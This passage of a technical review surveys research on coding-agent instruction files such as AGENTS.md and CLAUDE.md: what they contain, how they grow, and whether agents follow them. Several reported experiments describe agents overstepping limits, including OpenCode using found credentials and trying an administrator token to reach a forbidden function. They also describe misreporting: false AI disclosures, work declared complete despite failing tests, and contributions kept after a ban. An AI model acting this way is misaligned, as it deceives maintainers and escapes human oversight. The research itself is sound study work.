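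Even the ten lines guarantee less than they seem to. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's settings file specifies. If a colleague changes that entry to a command that always succeeds, the gate still works as written but no longer tests anything. A reviewer can find this by checking what `npm test` runs, but has to think to look.

A larger limit appears when the program itself calls a model. Xu and colleagues write Run_ω(Σ) for the set of results that a model might produce when it follows the instruction ω in the state Σ. Under their rule, such a step can finish with any result U that belongs to this set and passes a check. The code determines when the step runs, what it can read and what the check requires, but not which of the permitted results it produces.

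In the release program, the model writes the notes for users. A check could confirm that the notes mention the version number, but it would be much harder to write one that detects when they omit a change that breaks customers' software. Suppose the team gets tired of unreliable tests and replaces the condition on the exit code with a call that asks a model whether the failures are serious. The steps still run in the same order, and a diagram of the workflow would look the same, but a model now decides whether to continue by answering a question in English. Most of the difficulties with the paragraph therefore apply to that line too.

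Splitting a text procedure into coded steps doesn't necessarily help either. Xu and colleagues describe a version of the patient example in which Python code passes work from one model call to the next. One step still receives the referral, medical record and care history together and has to apply the whole "or" condition, so the agent can make the same mistakes in that step.

Workflow code still has one advantage in that it confines the uncertainty. In the original release program, a reviewer can't predict the notes but can establish that they can't change the test results or what the person typed. The reviewer should still check that `update_version` doesn't pass the notes to a command line, where stray text could run as a command. In the paragraph version, the model that writes the notes also makes the other decisions.

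Comparing an instruction file with the ten-line program makes sense for a release, which follows the same steps each time and so can be written as either code or prose. For open-ended work such as fixing a bug, the usual alternative to an instruction file is an agent that relies only on its training and the request, which leaves a reviewer with even less to read.

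## What instruction files contain: studies of public repositories

Several research groups have counted and classified what projects write in the thousands of instruction files in public repositories. Their results are relevant to the audit questions that a reviewer can answer by reading: what a file covers, whether its statements conflict and who changed it. The results can't show whether an agent received the text or acted on it. For that, researchers have to compare the files with agents' work. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) does this with 6,541 commits from 268 repositories, but only some instructions leave a trace in a commit.

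### A census of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md

Zarzycki listed every public GitHub repository in thirteen programming languages that had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and some activity in the 90 days before 16 October 2026, leaving out forks and archived projects. Projects were included whether or not they used agents, so the list can show how common the files are. Of the 22,854 repositories, 6,006, or 26.3%, had an AGENTS.md, a CLAUDE.md or both in the root directory. The share was 23.2% among projects with fewer than 5,000 stars and 59.6% among the 89 with the most stars. By language, it ranged from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript.

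*AgentTorrent* (Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar rate in a broader sample that included projects with as few as ten stars. In that sample, 10,944 of 40,901 projects had some configuration for a coding agent, though this count also includes skills, hooks and settings. Neither study covers companies' private repositories. Early adopters also seem unusual. In the census, projects about language models or agents made up 27.9% of repositories with instruction files, compared with 13.3% of similar repositories without them.

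Zarzycki treated a repository's two root files as one instruction set and used Claude models to divide the text into 341,852 statements, each making one claim or giving one instruction. The median set has 818 words, and a tenth of the sets have more than 3,000. On average, 52.6% of a repository's statements are rules, 29.8% are descriptions and 17.6% are references, such as commands and pointers to other files. "Always ask before publishing" is a rule, while "the billing service is written in Go" is a description. Almost half of a typical set therefore does not directly tell the agent what to do, though descriptions can still affect its behavior.

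Code conventions are the most common subject for rules, and 74.4% of repositories have at least one rule about them. Rules about building and delivery appear in 72.6%, and rules about how the agent works in 67.3%. Specific requirements are less widespread. The most common one, to verify work before declaring it done, appears in 49.7% of repositories. An auditor therefore can't assume that a project has written down even a basic expectation.

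Only 3.5% of directives (Zarzycki's term, which covers permissions as well as rules) are vague, though 40.5% of repositories contain at least one vague directive. This is somewhat encouraging for readers trying to tell what each statement means, but a concrete instruction can still be ambiguous, as "the full test suite" was in the release example. About 74% of directives give no reason, and only 10.8% of repositories ever cite an incident or other evidence for a rule. When a rule comes without a reason, a reviewer can see what it requires but has little basis for judging whether the project still needs it.

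Some rules affect the evidence available to an auditor. Many coding agents add a line crediting the tool to their commit messages. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% forbid this credit and 3.5% require it. In a project that forbids it, an auditor who searches the history for the agent's commits may find none, even if the agent wrote most of the code.

The subject percentages may be unreliable. Zarzycki coded 60 statements by hand before looking at the models' answers. Excluding references, the hand coding agreed with the models on whether a statement was a description or a rule in 82–83% of cases, but it agreed on the broad subject area in only 43–50%. The larger Claude models agreed with each other far more closely, so running a second model would not have revealed the problem. Coding was difficult partly because a single line in these files often describes, refers and instructs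 at once.

### Comparison with the files of 2025

Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the main earlier baseline in *Agent READMEs*. They collected 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories, starting from projects to which coding agents had already contributed and requiring only five stars. The median lengths were 485 words for CLAUDE.md, 335.5 for AGENTS.md and 535 for the instruction file for GitHub's Copilot.

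They measured readability with the Flesch Reading Ease formula, in which a higher score means easier text:

FRE = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

CLAUDE.md files had a median readability score of 42, in the range of college-level text, and AGENTS.md files a median of 51. These scores are weak evidence of whether a reviewer would understand the files. When an inspector labelled 100 of them as easy, normal or hard without seeing the scores, the labels correlated only weakly with the scores, at 0.19. Files full of short commands scored as easy, while files that explained a system's architecture scored as hard, although a reviewer may need that explanation.

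Two inspectors labeled 332 of the files by hand, using 16 content categories, and a third settled their disagreements. Testing appeared in 75.9% of files, architecture in 68.1% and instructions for building and running the software in 63.0%. Security appeared in only 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. A file that doesn't mention security is an incomplete statement of policy, but the project may still have permission settings that block dangerous actions.

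Zarzycki applied the same 16 categories to the 2026 files. A model did the labelling, and it assigned more categories than human coders had, so Zarzycki corrected its results with a formula from medical screening:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Here q is the share of files that the model labelled as containing a given category. Se is the share of files containing the category that the model labels, and Sp is the share of files without it that the model leaves unlabelled. The table compares the corrected estimates with the earlier hand coding of only the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, so its 2025 figures differ slightly from those above. Ranges are 95% intervals.

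| Category | 2025 study | 2026 census |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | 83% (77–87) | 67% (51–75) |
| Build and run | 71% (64–76) | 49% (27–61) |
| Architecture | 71% (64–76) | 70% (63–75) |
| Security | 17% (13–23) | 28% (22–33) |
| The agent's role and conduct | 22% (17–28) | 71% (59–92) |

The two samples differ in popularity and in how the researchers chose them, so the gaps may reflect different kinds of project instead of a change over time. They don't establish that projects now write less about builds and more about how agents should behave. The comparison of build instructions also depends on a large correction. Before it, the 2026 figure was 78.5%, which would have reversed the result.

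The evidence is firmer that new adopters have moved away from starting with CLAUDE.md alone. In the census, 73.7% of projects that adopted instruction files between January and August 2025 started that way, but only 17.1% of those that adopted them after April 2026 did. Most of the rest started with AGENTS.md or with both files.

Instructions have also spread beyond the main file. In *GHAgentFiles*, Cardoen, Mens and Decan collected file histories from 27,717 repositories up to July 2026. Skill files were rare before November 2025, but by July 2026 the repositories contained 47,572 of them, compared with 58,372 instruction files of all formats. Baltes and colleagues found 10,662 imports in 2,170 repositories. In 176 repositories, one imported file loads another. A reviewer who wants to read everything that governs an agent therefore has to follow the imports. The census covers only root files,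 so it doesn't show what the reviewer would find there.

### Configuration smells

A "code smell" is a feature of a program that suggests a problem without proving one. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to instruction files. They gathered advice from 14 articles, some by companies such as Anthropic and GitHub, and reduced it to six smells. They then looked for these in 100 files from popular projects, collected in January 2026. They detected two of the smells with simple counts and used a language model to look for the other four. One of the researchers checked each case the model reported, and the table includes only the confirmed cases for those four.

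| Smell | Definition | Files out of 100 | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | The file repeats rules that a linter or formatter (a program that checks or fixes code style) already applies | 58 | "Indent with two spaces", in a project whose formatter does this |
| Context bloat | The file has 200 lines or more | 42 | A 600-line file that includes the product's feature list |
| Skill leakage | Instructions for a rare task load in every session | 29 | Five steps for adding a new currency |
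| Init fossilization | Nobody has changed the file since its first commit | 24 | A generated overview that lists a deleted folder |
| Conflicting instructions | Two instructions contradict each other | 16 | "Always ask before publishing" and "Publish patch releases once tests pass" |
| Blind reference | The file names a document without saying what it is for | 14 | "See `docs/process.md`." |

Of the files, 91 contained at least one smell. The model flagged 28 files as having conflicts, but the check rejected 12 of them, so an automated search for contradictions raises many false alarms. Nobody checked the files in which the model found nothing, so more than the remaining 16 files may contain conflicts.

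Conflicting instructions are the smell that matters most for auditing, and they become harder to rule out as a file grows. A file with n instructions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could contradict each other, which is 741 pairs for 39 instructions and more than 8,500 for 131. Of the files with a confirmed conflict, 81% were at least 200 lines long, compared with 42% of all the files. Longer files have more chances for a contradiction, which alone could explain much of this difference.

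Lint leakage leaves a project with the same policy in two places, the linter's settings and the instruction file. The linter enforces the rule in any case, but the two versions can differ. If a developer raises the line limit from 80 to 100 characters in the linter's settings and forgets the instruction file, a reviewer who reads only that file would record the wrong limit.

Init fossilization is the weakest warning sign of the six. It is named after the `/init` command, which has an agent draft a first instruction file, but dos Santos and colleagues counted any file with a single commit, generated or not. All 24 projects had made other commits since, so some of the files are probably out of date, although a short file may still be right. In Zarzycki's census, 82.4% of instruction sets that show signs of a generator had later edits, compared with 81.7% of the others, so generated files don't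 seem especially prone to neglect.

The catalogue is based entirely on practitioners' advice about what confuses agents or wastes context. The study ran no agents, and finding out whether a smell makes an agent less likely to complete a task would require experiments.

### Why the files keep growing

Edits to instruction files mostly add text. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues inspected 100 later edits by hand and found that 66 added instructions, 32 revised existing ones, and at most 19 deleted any. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed individual instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues' list. A program split each version of a file into single instructions and matched them with those in the next version, allowing for small changes in wording. It counted an instruction with no match as gone. This produced 247,694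 instruction lifetimes.

The average number of instructions in a file peaked at 226% above the first version. But the median file grew by only about a fifth, and 26.6% of repositories with more than one version ended up with fewer instructions than they started with. The median file had 39 instructions at the end of its history, and a tenth of files had 131 or more.

About two-thirds of deleted instructions were removed in wholesale rewrites, which Chakrabarti defined as commits that remove at least three-quarters of a file's instructions. In 52 files with enough history on both sides of a rewrite, the number of instructions grew by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and by 4.8% after it.

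Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why they added a rule. Suppose two lines in a file both cause the agent to run the tests. Deleting either one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but deleting both stops the testing. A maintainer who doesn't know what the lines are for would have to try combinations, and n instructions have 2ⁿ of them. Someone who remembers the reason can decide at once. If memory fades, the chance that anyone deletes a rule should fall as the rule ages, and the histories fit this curve:

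h(a) = s × e^(−ba)

Here h(a) is the chance that a commit to the file deletes an instruction that is a commits old. With the fitted values s = 0.072 and b = 0.222, this chance halves about every three commits. The sum of h(a) over all ages from one commit onwards is only about 0.29, so roughly e^(−0.29), or three-quarters, of all instructions would never be deleted individually. The file therefore grows as new instructions are added, until somebody rewrites it.

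The falling curve is good evidence against the simplest alternative, that maintainers remove rules as they go out of date, because that would make older rules disappear more often. An instruction's author was also 1.33 times as likely as other people to delete it, which fits the idea that authors remember more. But nobody asked the maintainers what they remembered, and some old rules may survive because they were the most useful from the start. Chakrabarti tested one version of that idea, and it fitted the data worse. The paper's claim that files grow until agents stop working has less support. In 5% of the 1,018 rewrite commits, maintainers wrote in the subject line that the file was too long, and in none did they write that it had stopped working.

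As a remedy, Chakrabarti tested putting a comment beside each instruction to record why somebody added it. The main experiment used hidden requirements from IFEval, a benchmark of requirements that code can check, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly four paragraphs. One model answered tasks using a list of instructions, and a checker returned vague complaints, for example that the word count was off. A second model added and deleted instructions on the list. In some runs, the second model could also write and read comments, which the harness removed before the first model saw the list.

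After 51 rounds, lists maintained without comments were 211% longer than the benchmark's own instructions, while lists with comments were 1.4% longer. Both kinds satisfied 44% of the hidden requirements, compared with about 86% for the benchmark's instructions. These results come from very small lists, with two or three instructions in the ideal version. In a separate test, maintainers that read comments copied from unrelated tasks kept their lists just as short, but the share of requirements satisfied was about five percentage points lower, apparently because a wrong reason can lead a maintainer to delete a rule that the agent needs.

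Chakrabarti also tried the method once on instruction files from 11 real projects, using comments that a model reconstructed from each project's history. According to two model judges, agents satisfied 44.2% of the relevant instructions with the pruned files, slightly more than the 42.1% they satisfied with the original files. The figure was 37.6% when the maintaining model had no comments.

Recorded reasons may be useful to an auditor even if they don't shrink the file, because they help predict what an edit would change. A team can already keep them in CLAUDE.md, in the kind of HTML comment that Claude Code strips out.

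### Who writes the files, and who reviews them

Version control can partly show who changed an instruction file. For each revision, GHAgentFiles stores the content, the date, and the names of the author and the committer. But Cardoen and colleagues report no findings about authorship, and their dataset contains no record of reviews. It also covers only the main line of a project's history, so when a project merges a branch, the recorded name may be that of the person who merged it rather than the person who wrote the rule.

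The named author may not have composed the text either. In Zarzycki's census, 17.7% of instruction sets began in a commit that credits an AI tool, and 41.7% had at least one such commit in their history. Baltes and colleagues found such a credit in the commits that introduced 23.8% of context files. Both studies miss uncredited AI help, and a credit doesn't show which sentences the tool wrote.

In 93 of Zarzycki's instruction sets, a framework or development tool had inserted its own block of text, so part of what looks like a team's policy can come from a supplier. The most common block, found in 44 sets, comes from the web framework Next.js and warns the model that the framework may differ from what it learned in training.

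Few people seem to discuss these changes. Dos Santos and colleagues examined 383 pull requests (proposed changes that others can comment on before a project accepts them) that touched instruction files. They found relevant discussion of the files in 17, and only two of those discussions concerned problems with the configuration. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports that 71.9% of changes to instruction files received no substantive review in a sample of 2,870 pull requests from 2,246 popular repositories. An approval is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered what a new rule would do.

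Using an agent doesn't yet solve this. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* also tested Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code on 468 pull requests with 1,962 verified concerns about the proposed instructions. The agents found between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns.

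## Whether instruction files change behaviour as intended

A reviewer who reads a proposed instruction has to guess how it will affect an agent's behaviour. Running the agent on the same tasks with and without the instruction tests this more directly.

Such experiments can show that agents act differently, on average, when an instruction is in the context. This is evidence that the instruction influences behaviour, but not that it determines it. An instruction determines behaviour if the agent takes the prescribed action every time the instruction applies, whatever else the context contains. The exit-code check in the release program determines whether the program can publish. To rely on the release paragraph in the same way, an auditor would need evidence that it determines what the agent does.

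### Success and cost

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files help agents fix bugs and add features. It used 138 Python tasks built from past changes to 12 lesser-known repositories whose developers had committed an instruction file, and 300 SWE-bench tasks from popular repositories without one. Each agent tried each task once with no file and once with an agent-generated file. On the 138 tasks, it also tried once with the developers' own file. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a small open model. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed all the tests.

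Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the SWE-bench tasks and by 2% on the new ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. Chance could easily produce any of these differences. The effect on cost was clearer. Agents with generated files took more steps in every setting and cost 20% to 23% more per task. The developers' files raised the average cost from $1.15 to $1.30 for Claude Code and from $0.38 to $0.54 for Codex with GPT-5.2, though the Codex figures have wide margins of error.

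The files did affect what the agents did. Agents used uv, a package manager for Python, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one repository, use fell from 2.5 times per task when mentioned to fewer than 0.05 when not. Part of this gap may arise because the projects that mention uv are the ones set up to use it. But on the same tasks, agents also used such tools more with the file than without it, ran more tests and read more files.

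Codebase overviews, which agents' makers often recommend, didn't help agents find the relevant files in fewer steps. GPT-5.1 mini took longer with them because it searched for instruction files that were already in its context. In their abstract for the ICLR conference, Gloaguen and colleagues concluded that unnecessary requirements make tasks harder. The current version of the paper presents this as a hypothesis, supported by the finding that GPT-5.2 used 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files. Removing particular categories of instruction from generated files made no difference, so no single kind of requirement seems to be responsible.

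Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found instead that the files reduced running time and output tokens. They had Codex, with the model gpt-5.2-codex, recreate 124 small pull requests from ten repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell 28.6%, from 99 seconds to 70, and the median number of output tokens fell 16.6%. The median number of input tokens hardly changed. They didn't test whether the code was correct. They inspected 50 of the outputs and confirmed only that these were real attempts at the task.

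*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three Python repositories. Each agent worked with no project guidance, with the full AGENTS.md in its prompt, or with reference files it could consult when needed. Three repeats of each combination gave 288 usable runs. Claude Code passed the hidden tests in 53.3% of runs without guidance and 55.6% with AGENTS.md, while Codex passed in 58.8% without guidance and 56.9% with AGENTS.md.

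This is weak evidence that the files have no effect on correctness. In Khatri's simulations, the design detected a true difference of 30 percentage points only 57% of the time, and detecting a difference of 10 points reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. The failed attempts are more informative. In one task, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired but wrote code that retried after a failure. In another, it knew which rule the compiler should enforce but connected the check incorrectly. Khatri found no near miss that a missing fact about the repository would explain, so a better description of the project probably wouldn't have helped.

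### Why these results can all hold

The findings on success don't conflict, because Lulla and colleagues didn't measure it and the other two studies found no reliable change. In these studies, success means passing tests, but many instructions have other aims. For example, a file can get an agent to ask before publishing, as intended, without changing the pass rate.

The findings on cost are harder to reconcile. Two of the studies ran Codex with versions of GPT-5.2, but output tokens fell in one, while reasoning tokens, which providers usually bill as output, rose in the other. Khatri suggests that the earlier studies disagree because they used different families of agent, but this explanation doesn't fit well. Khatri describes the work by Gloaguen and colleagues as a study of Claude-family agents, although three of its four agent-model pairs used other models.

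Differences in the tasks and files are a more likely explanation. Lulla and colleagues chose pull requests with at most 100 changed lines and five files, and only from projects whose AGENTS.md covered conventions, architecture and a project description. The other benchmark's new tasks came from changes that averaged 119 edited lines, with a maximum of almost 2,000.

One of Khatri's repositories shows how a file's content could matter. The AGENTS.md for opshin, a compiler, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code started the full suite 3.67 times per run without the warning and 2.44 times with it, and average run time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. In another repository, where there was little to warn about, runs took longer with guidance. These comparisons cover only a few tasks and could be due to chance, but it is plausible that a file saves time when it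 steers an agent away from slow work and adds time when it asks for more testing.

Random variation complicates all such comparisons. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a trial in which an agent worked in two copies of a project, identical except that one had a twelve-line AGENTS.md. In the first pair of runs on the harder task, the agent was 44% slower and 41% more expensive with the file, for identical output. Repeating each condition five times showed that it was wrong to conclude from that pair that the file slowed the agent and raised its cost.

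### A simple rule that agents often skipped

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured compliance directly, using a rule that any agent could understand and a program could check. The rule required Claude Code to begin the body of every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. The experiment covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions in two TypeScript projects, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. Without the rule, no model added the comment to any of 1,669 functions. With the rule at the top of a 250-line CLAUDE.md, Sonnet 4.6 added it to 67.7% of functions.

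The rule therefore had a very large effect, but the agent still left out the comment in about a third of cases. Someone reading the file would have correctly expected the comment to appear but couldn't have predicted which functions would lack it. A short script could have added the comment to every function.

McMillan also varied the features of the file that practitioners worry about:

| Feature | Conditions | Compliance |
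|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Five positions from top to bottom | 61.8% to 67.7% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with two further nested files | 67.7%, 68.2% and 61.7% |
| Contradiction in another file | Absent or present | 63.7% and 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically detectable. The evidence of no effect is fairly strong for length and contradiction, but for position and the number of files, the experiment can rule out only effects larger than about six percentage points.

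Surprisingly, compliance with the rule about `// @tracked` stayed the same when CLAUDE.md imported a conflicting AGENTS.md that told the agent not to put ordinary comments inside function bodies. A reviewer would be right to report the conflict, but could not assume from it that the agent's behaviour had changed. The smells that dos Santos and colleagues catalogued may still matter for other reasons. Adding a one-line comment is also unusually easy, so these results may not extend to harder instructions.

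The task mattered more than the layout of the file. Compliance was 84.4% when the agent built a button and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. It also tended to fall during a session, with each additional function lowering the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. Odds are the chance that the agent complies divided by the chance that it doesn't. At a steady rate of decline, the odds after ten more functions would be:

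odds after ten functions = starting odds × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ starting odds × 0.56

An agent that began at 80% compliance, or odds of 4 to 1, would then be at about 69%. The actual decline was uneven and differed between tasks. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it, so it needs an independent repeat. The rule's text can also disappear from a long session if a summary replaces it.

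### When the instructions are out of date

Following a file closely can also be a problem if the file is out of date. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files were never changed after their first commit. Files in active projects can also become outdated. After the developers of Supabase, a database platform, moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a skill file for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days.

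Xu and Wu tested how agents respond when an instruction file conflicts with the code. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file prescribed one set of conventions and the working code followed another. A file might require `print` where every module used a logging library, or specify a different format for amounts of money than the one the code used. Each convention was the outdated one in some projects and the current one in others, so a model's preference for one convention couldn't explain the results. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

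The new code followed the outdated file in 90.1% of 720 choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it also rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the conventions in the existing code when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency in its final reply. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Both agents reported conflicts in every run, neither rewrote existing code, and all the tests passed.

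Xu and Wu think agents follow the instruction file over the code because the two reach the model differently. The harness delivers the file as an instruction, and Claude Code introduces it with a statement that the instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". The code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority as a defence against prompt injection. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other possible causes. A stricter test would be to move the same outdated line into an ordinary document that the agent opens with a tool, and check whether the agent still follows it.

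The added sentence isn't right for every project. In all 40 projects the file was outdated, but a team may write down a new convention before converting the old code. An agent given that sentence would then probably follow the old convention. In either case the agent can see only that the file and the code disagree, so somebody has to tell it which one to trust.

This may be why one added sentence had a large effect when McMillan's contradictory line had none. The added sentence established which source takes precedence, while the contradictory line only added another demand. The added sentence was also in a personal file, so an auditor with only the repository would miss it.

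Commands and paths go out of date, just as conventions do. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) reports that agents do extra work when they act on outdated commands. In one comparison, the agent needed one tool call to check its work with a corrected instruction and two with the instruction removed, so an accurate line can save a little effort on every run.

### Rules that the agent never opens

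The previous experiments put the rule in the model's context, but open-source projects also keep rules in contribution guidelines and policy files that harnesses don't load automatically. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents find these rules for themselves. The study asked each of four agents to fix 106 real issues from 49 repositories with written rules about AI contributions, and to prepare a pull request for each issue. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, and Codex with GPT-5.5.

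The agents opened the relevant policy file in 12 of the 347 cases (3.5%) where the harness hadn't already loaded the rule. Yang and colleagues then tried quoting the rule in AGENTS.md so that the agent would receive it. Separately, they let agents finish without help, then sent one message to those that had broken the rule, naming it and asking for a correction. The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents.

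| What the rule requires | No help | Rule quoted in AGENTS.md | After one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Refuse to contribute, because the project bans AI work | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a step to a person | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

Corrections worked well when the agent only had to add something to its work, but mostly failed when it had to withdraw the work or hand it over. GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 cases where the correction was that the project banned AI work and the agent should withdraw. Refusing is especially difficult in this setup, because the user has asked for a fix and the correction comes only after the agent has made one. Even so, an instruction to stop seems much less dependable than an instruction to run a command.

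The abstract says that reminders and quotations improved both disclosure and verification, but in the detailed results, quoting the rule left verification almost unchanged for every agent. GPT-5.5 ran the required checks in 92% of runs with or without the quotation, while GPT-5.3-Codex ran them in 4% without it and 8% with it. GPT-5.5 evidently ran the checks by default, but an auditor who saw only that they had run could easily attribute them to the rule. Showing that an instruction caused a behaviour requires a comparison with runs that lacked the instruction.

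Agents can also appear to comply while giving false information. When disclosing their use of AI, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed the pull request as Claude. In other runs, the agent ticked a box in the project's template stating that no AI had been involved.

### Two reasonable rules that clash

A file can also produce an unwanted result even when it is current and the agent has received it and is trying to follow it. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) found such a case by accident in a preregistered experiment, where the researcher publishes the hypotheses and planned analysis before the first run. Dhuri wrote a 278-word rules file for a fictional regulated company and built small web applications with three-step tasks and hidden tests. Four agents did the tasks with no file, with the rules file, and with a neutral file of about the same length.

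Under one rule, the program had to require an idempotency key for any request that a client might send twice, for example after a lost connection. The key is a unique label that lets the program recognize a repeated request and avoid acting on it again. The rule's examples were webhooks (automatic messages between services) and payment calls. Another rule required the agent to implement exactly what each task asked and nothing more.

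One task asked for a way to issue API keys, the credentials that let other programs use a service. It didn't mention idempotency keys. The file supports both answers to whether the agent should have required one:

| Line in the rules file | For requiring a key | Against requiring a key |
|---|---|---|
| Retryable requests need an idempotency key | A client that retries could end up with two API keys | The examples are webhooks and payments |
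| Implement exactly what the task asks | The file says its constraints apply to every change | The task doesn't ask for one |
| If a requirement is ambiguous, choose the strictest reading consistent with the task | Requiring a key is stricter | The next sentence says not to invent scope |

The third line was meant to settle ambiguities, but it can support either answer. Codex required the key. The hidden tests sent ordinary requests without one, so the program rejected them, and only one of the three tests for that step passed. Codex had written its own tests for the behaviour it had chosen, and those passed. It reported that the feature was ready and mentioned the new requirement.

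The same reading affected six of Codex's 12 projects. The other agents mostly kept to what the task asked for:

| Agent | Hidden tests passed, no file | Rules file | Neutral file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Codex CLI | 99.0% | 67.7% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 99.1% | 96.7% | 97.9% |

In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported the work complete although fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. The 67.7% figure measures agreement with Dhuri's reading of the rules, which three of the agents happened to share. The result therefore doesn't mean that Codex lied or wrote poor code, and a reviewer at a payments company might well prefer its version.

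The experiment has serious limits. Dhuri wrote the rules, projects, tasks and tests, and scored the results. The main application files had only 57 to 123 lines. Each agent tried each combination once, so nobody knows how often Codex would choose the same reading again. The 11 steps come from only four projects, where later steps inherited the first mistake. Codex ran its default model, gpt-6.1-sol, instead of the one Dhuri had registered, and Gemini CLI completed fewer tasks because the prepaid credit ran out. Preregistration gives less protection here because Dhuri noticed the clash only afterwards. The registered question was whether the file would lower the pass rate by more than five percentage points across all agents, and the answer was inconclusive.

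These limits make the 31-point drop a poor estimate of the usual effect of such a conflict. They do less to weaken the observation that capable agents can read the same two sensible rules differently. A reviewer would have had trouble finding this conflict in advance, because the rules contradict each other only when a task involves a retryable request and doesn't mention keys.

Dhuri also put agents in situations where they could misuse a credential or take a destructive shortcut. In all five runs without a rules file, an access token OpenCode had found in the repository reached the service. When the file forbade using such credentials, no found token reached the service. But in one of those runs, OpenCode tried seven times to reach a forbidden function, once with an administrator's token from a backup file, and a gate blocked every attempt. In its final message, OpenCode acknowledged that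 AGENTS.md required a second person's approval for the action.

### What a reader can predict

An agent that receives the release paragraph will probably use `npm test` to run the tests, even if the team has since replaced that command. A reader can't tell whether the agent will run the tests before every release, or whether the paragraph will make releases more successful.

The evidence about "always ask before publishing" is mixed. No agent in the study by Yang and colleagues left a reserved step to a person without help, though each agent had only nine or ten valid runs and the agents seldom opened the policy files. In Dhuri's tests of destructive actions, agents asked for confirmation in 8 of 15 runs with the rules file and in 11 of 15 without any file. The samples are too small to show that the file made matters worse, but they suggest that whether an agent asks depends heavily on the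 model and the situation. A missed request for approval can't be undone once the package is public, so the team has more reason to turn this line into a check in code than any other line in the paragraph.

Broad tendencies seem to hold across models. Both of Xu and Wu's agents favoured the outdated file, all four of Yang and colleagues' agents ignored bans when they had no help, and success rates changed little with instruction files across several models. The details are much less consistent. The gap between 4% and 92% on required checks is between two models in the same harness, so the harness can't explain it. With the same version of Claude Code and the same file, McMillan measured 67.7% compliance for Sonnet 4.6 and 54.9% for Opus 4.6. The newer Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but with a different version of Claude Code and different reasoning settings, and it asked a question instead of writing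 code in about a quarter of its sessions.

Codex followed the instruction file more literally than other agents in both autumn 2026 experiments, even when this made tests fail. That is a useful warning for teams that use Codex, but two experiments with closely related models can't show whether the next version will behave the same way.

A team can test its own agent, but reliable answers take many runs. Yang and colleagues note that zero successes in 30 runs are consistent with a true success rate as high as 11.6%. By the same calculation, an agent that asks before publishing in all of 30 trials might still fail to ask up to 11.6% of the time. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 370 trials without a failure. Every trial would need to use the same model, harness and assembled context, with requests similar to those the agent will later receive.

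## What happens to rules when context is compacted

In a long session, the assembled context changes even if nobody edits a file. As the conversation nears the limit of the context window, the harness replaces most of it with a summary, so a rule the agent followed earlier may no longer be there. An auditor trying to explain an action late in the session has to know whether the rule was still in the context at that step.

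### How a harness replaces a conversation

After each model response, the harness compares the number of tokens in use with a threshold. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual threshold at 90% to 95% of the context window. Once the count passes the threshold, the harness sends the conversation to a model, usually the one doing the task, to be summarized.

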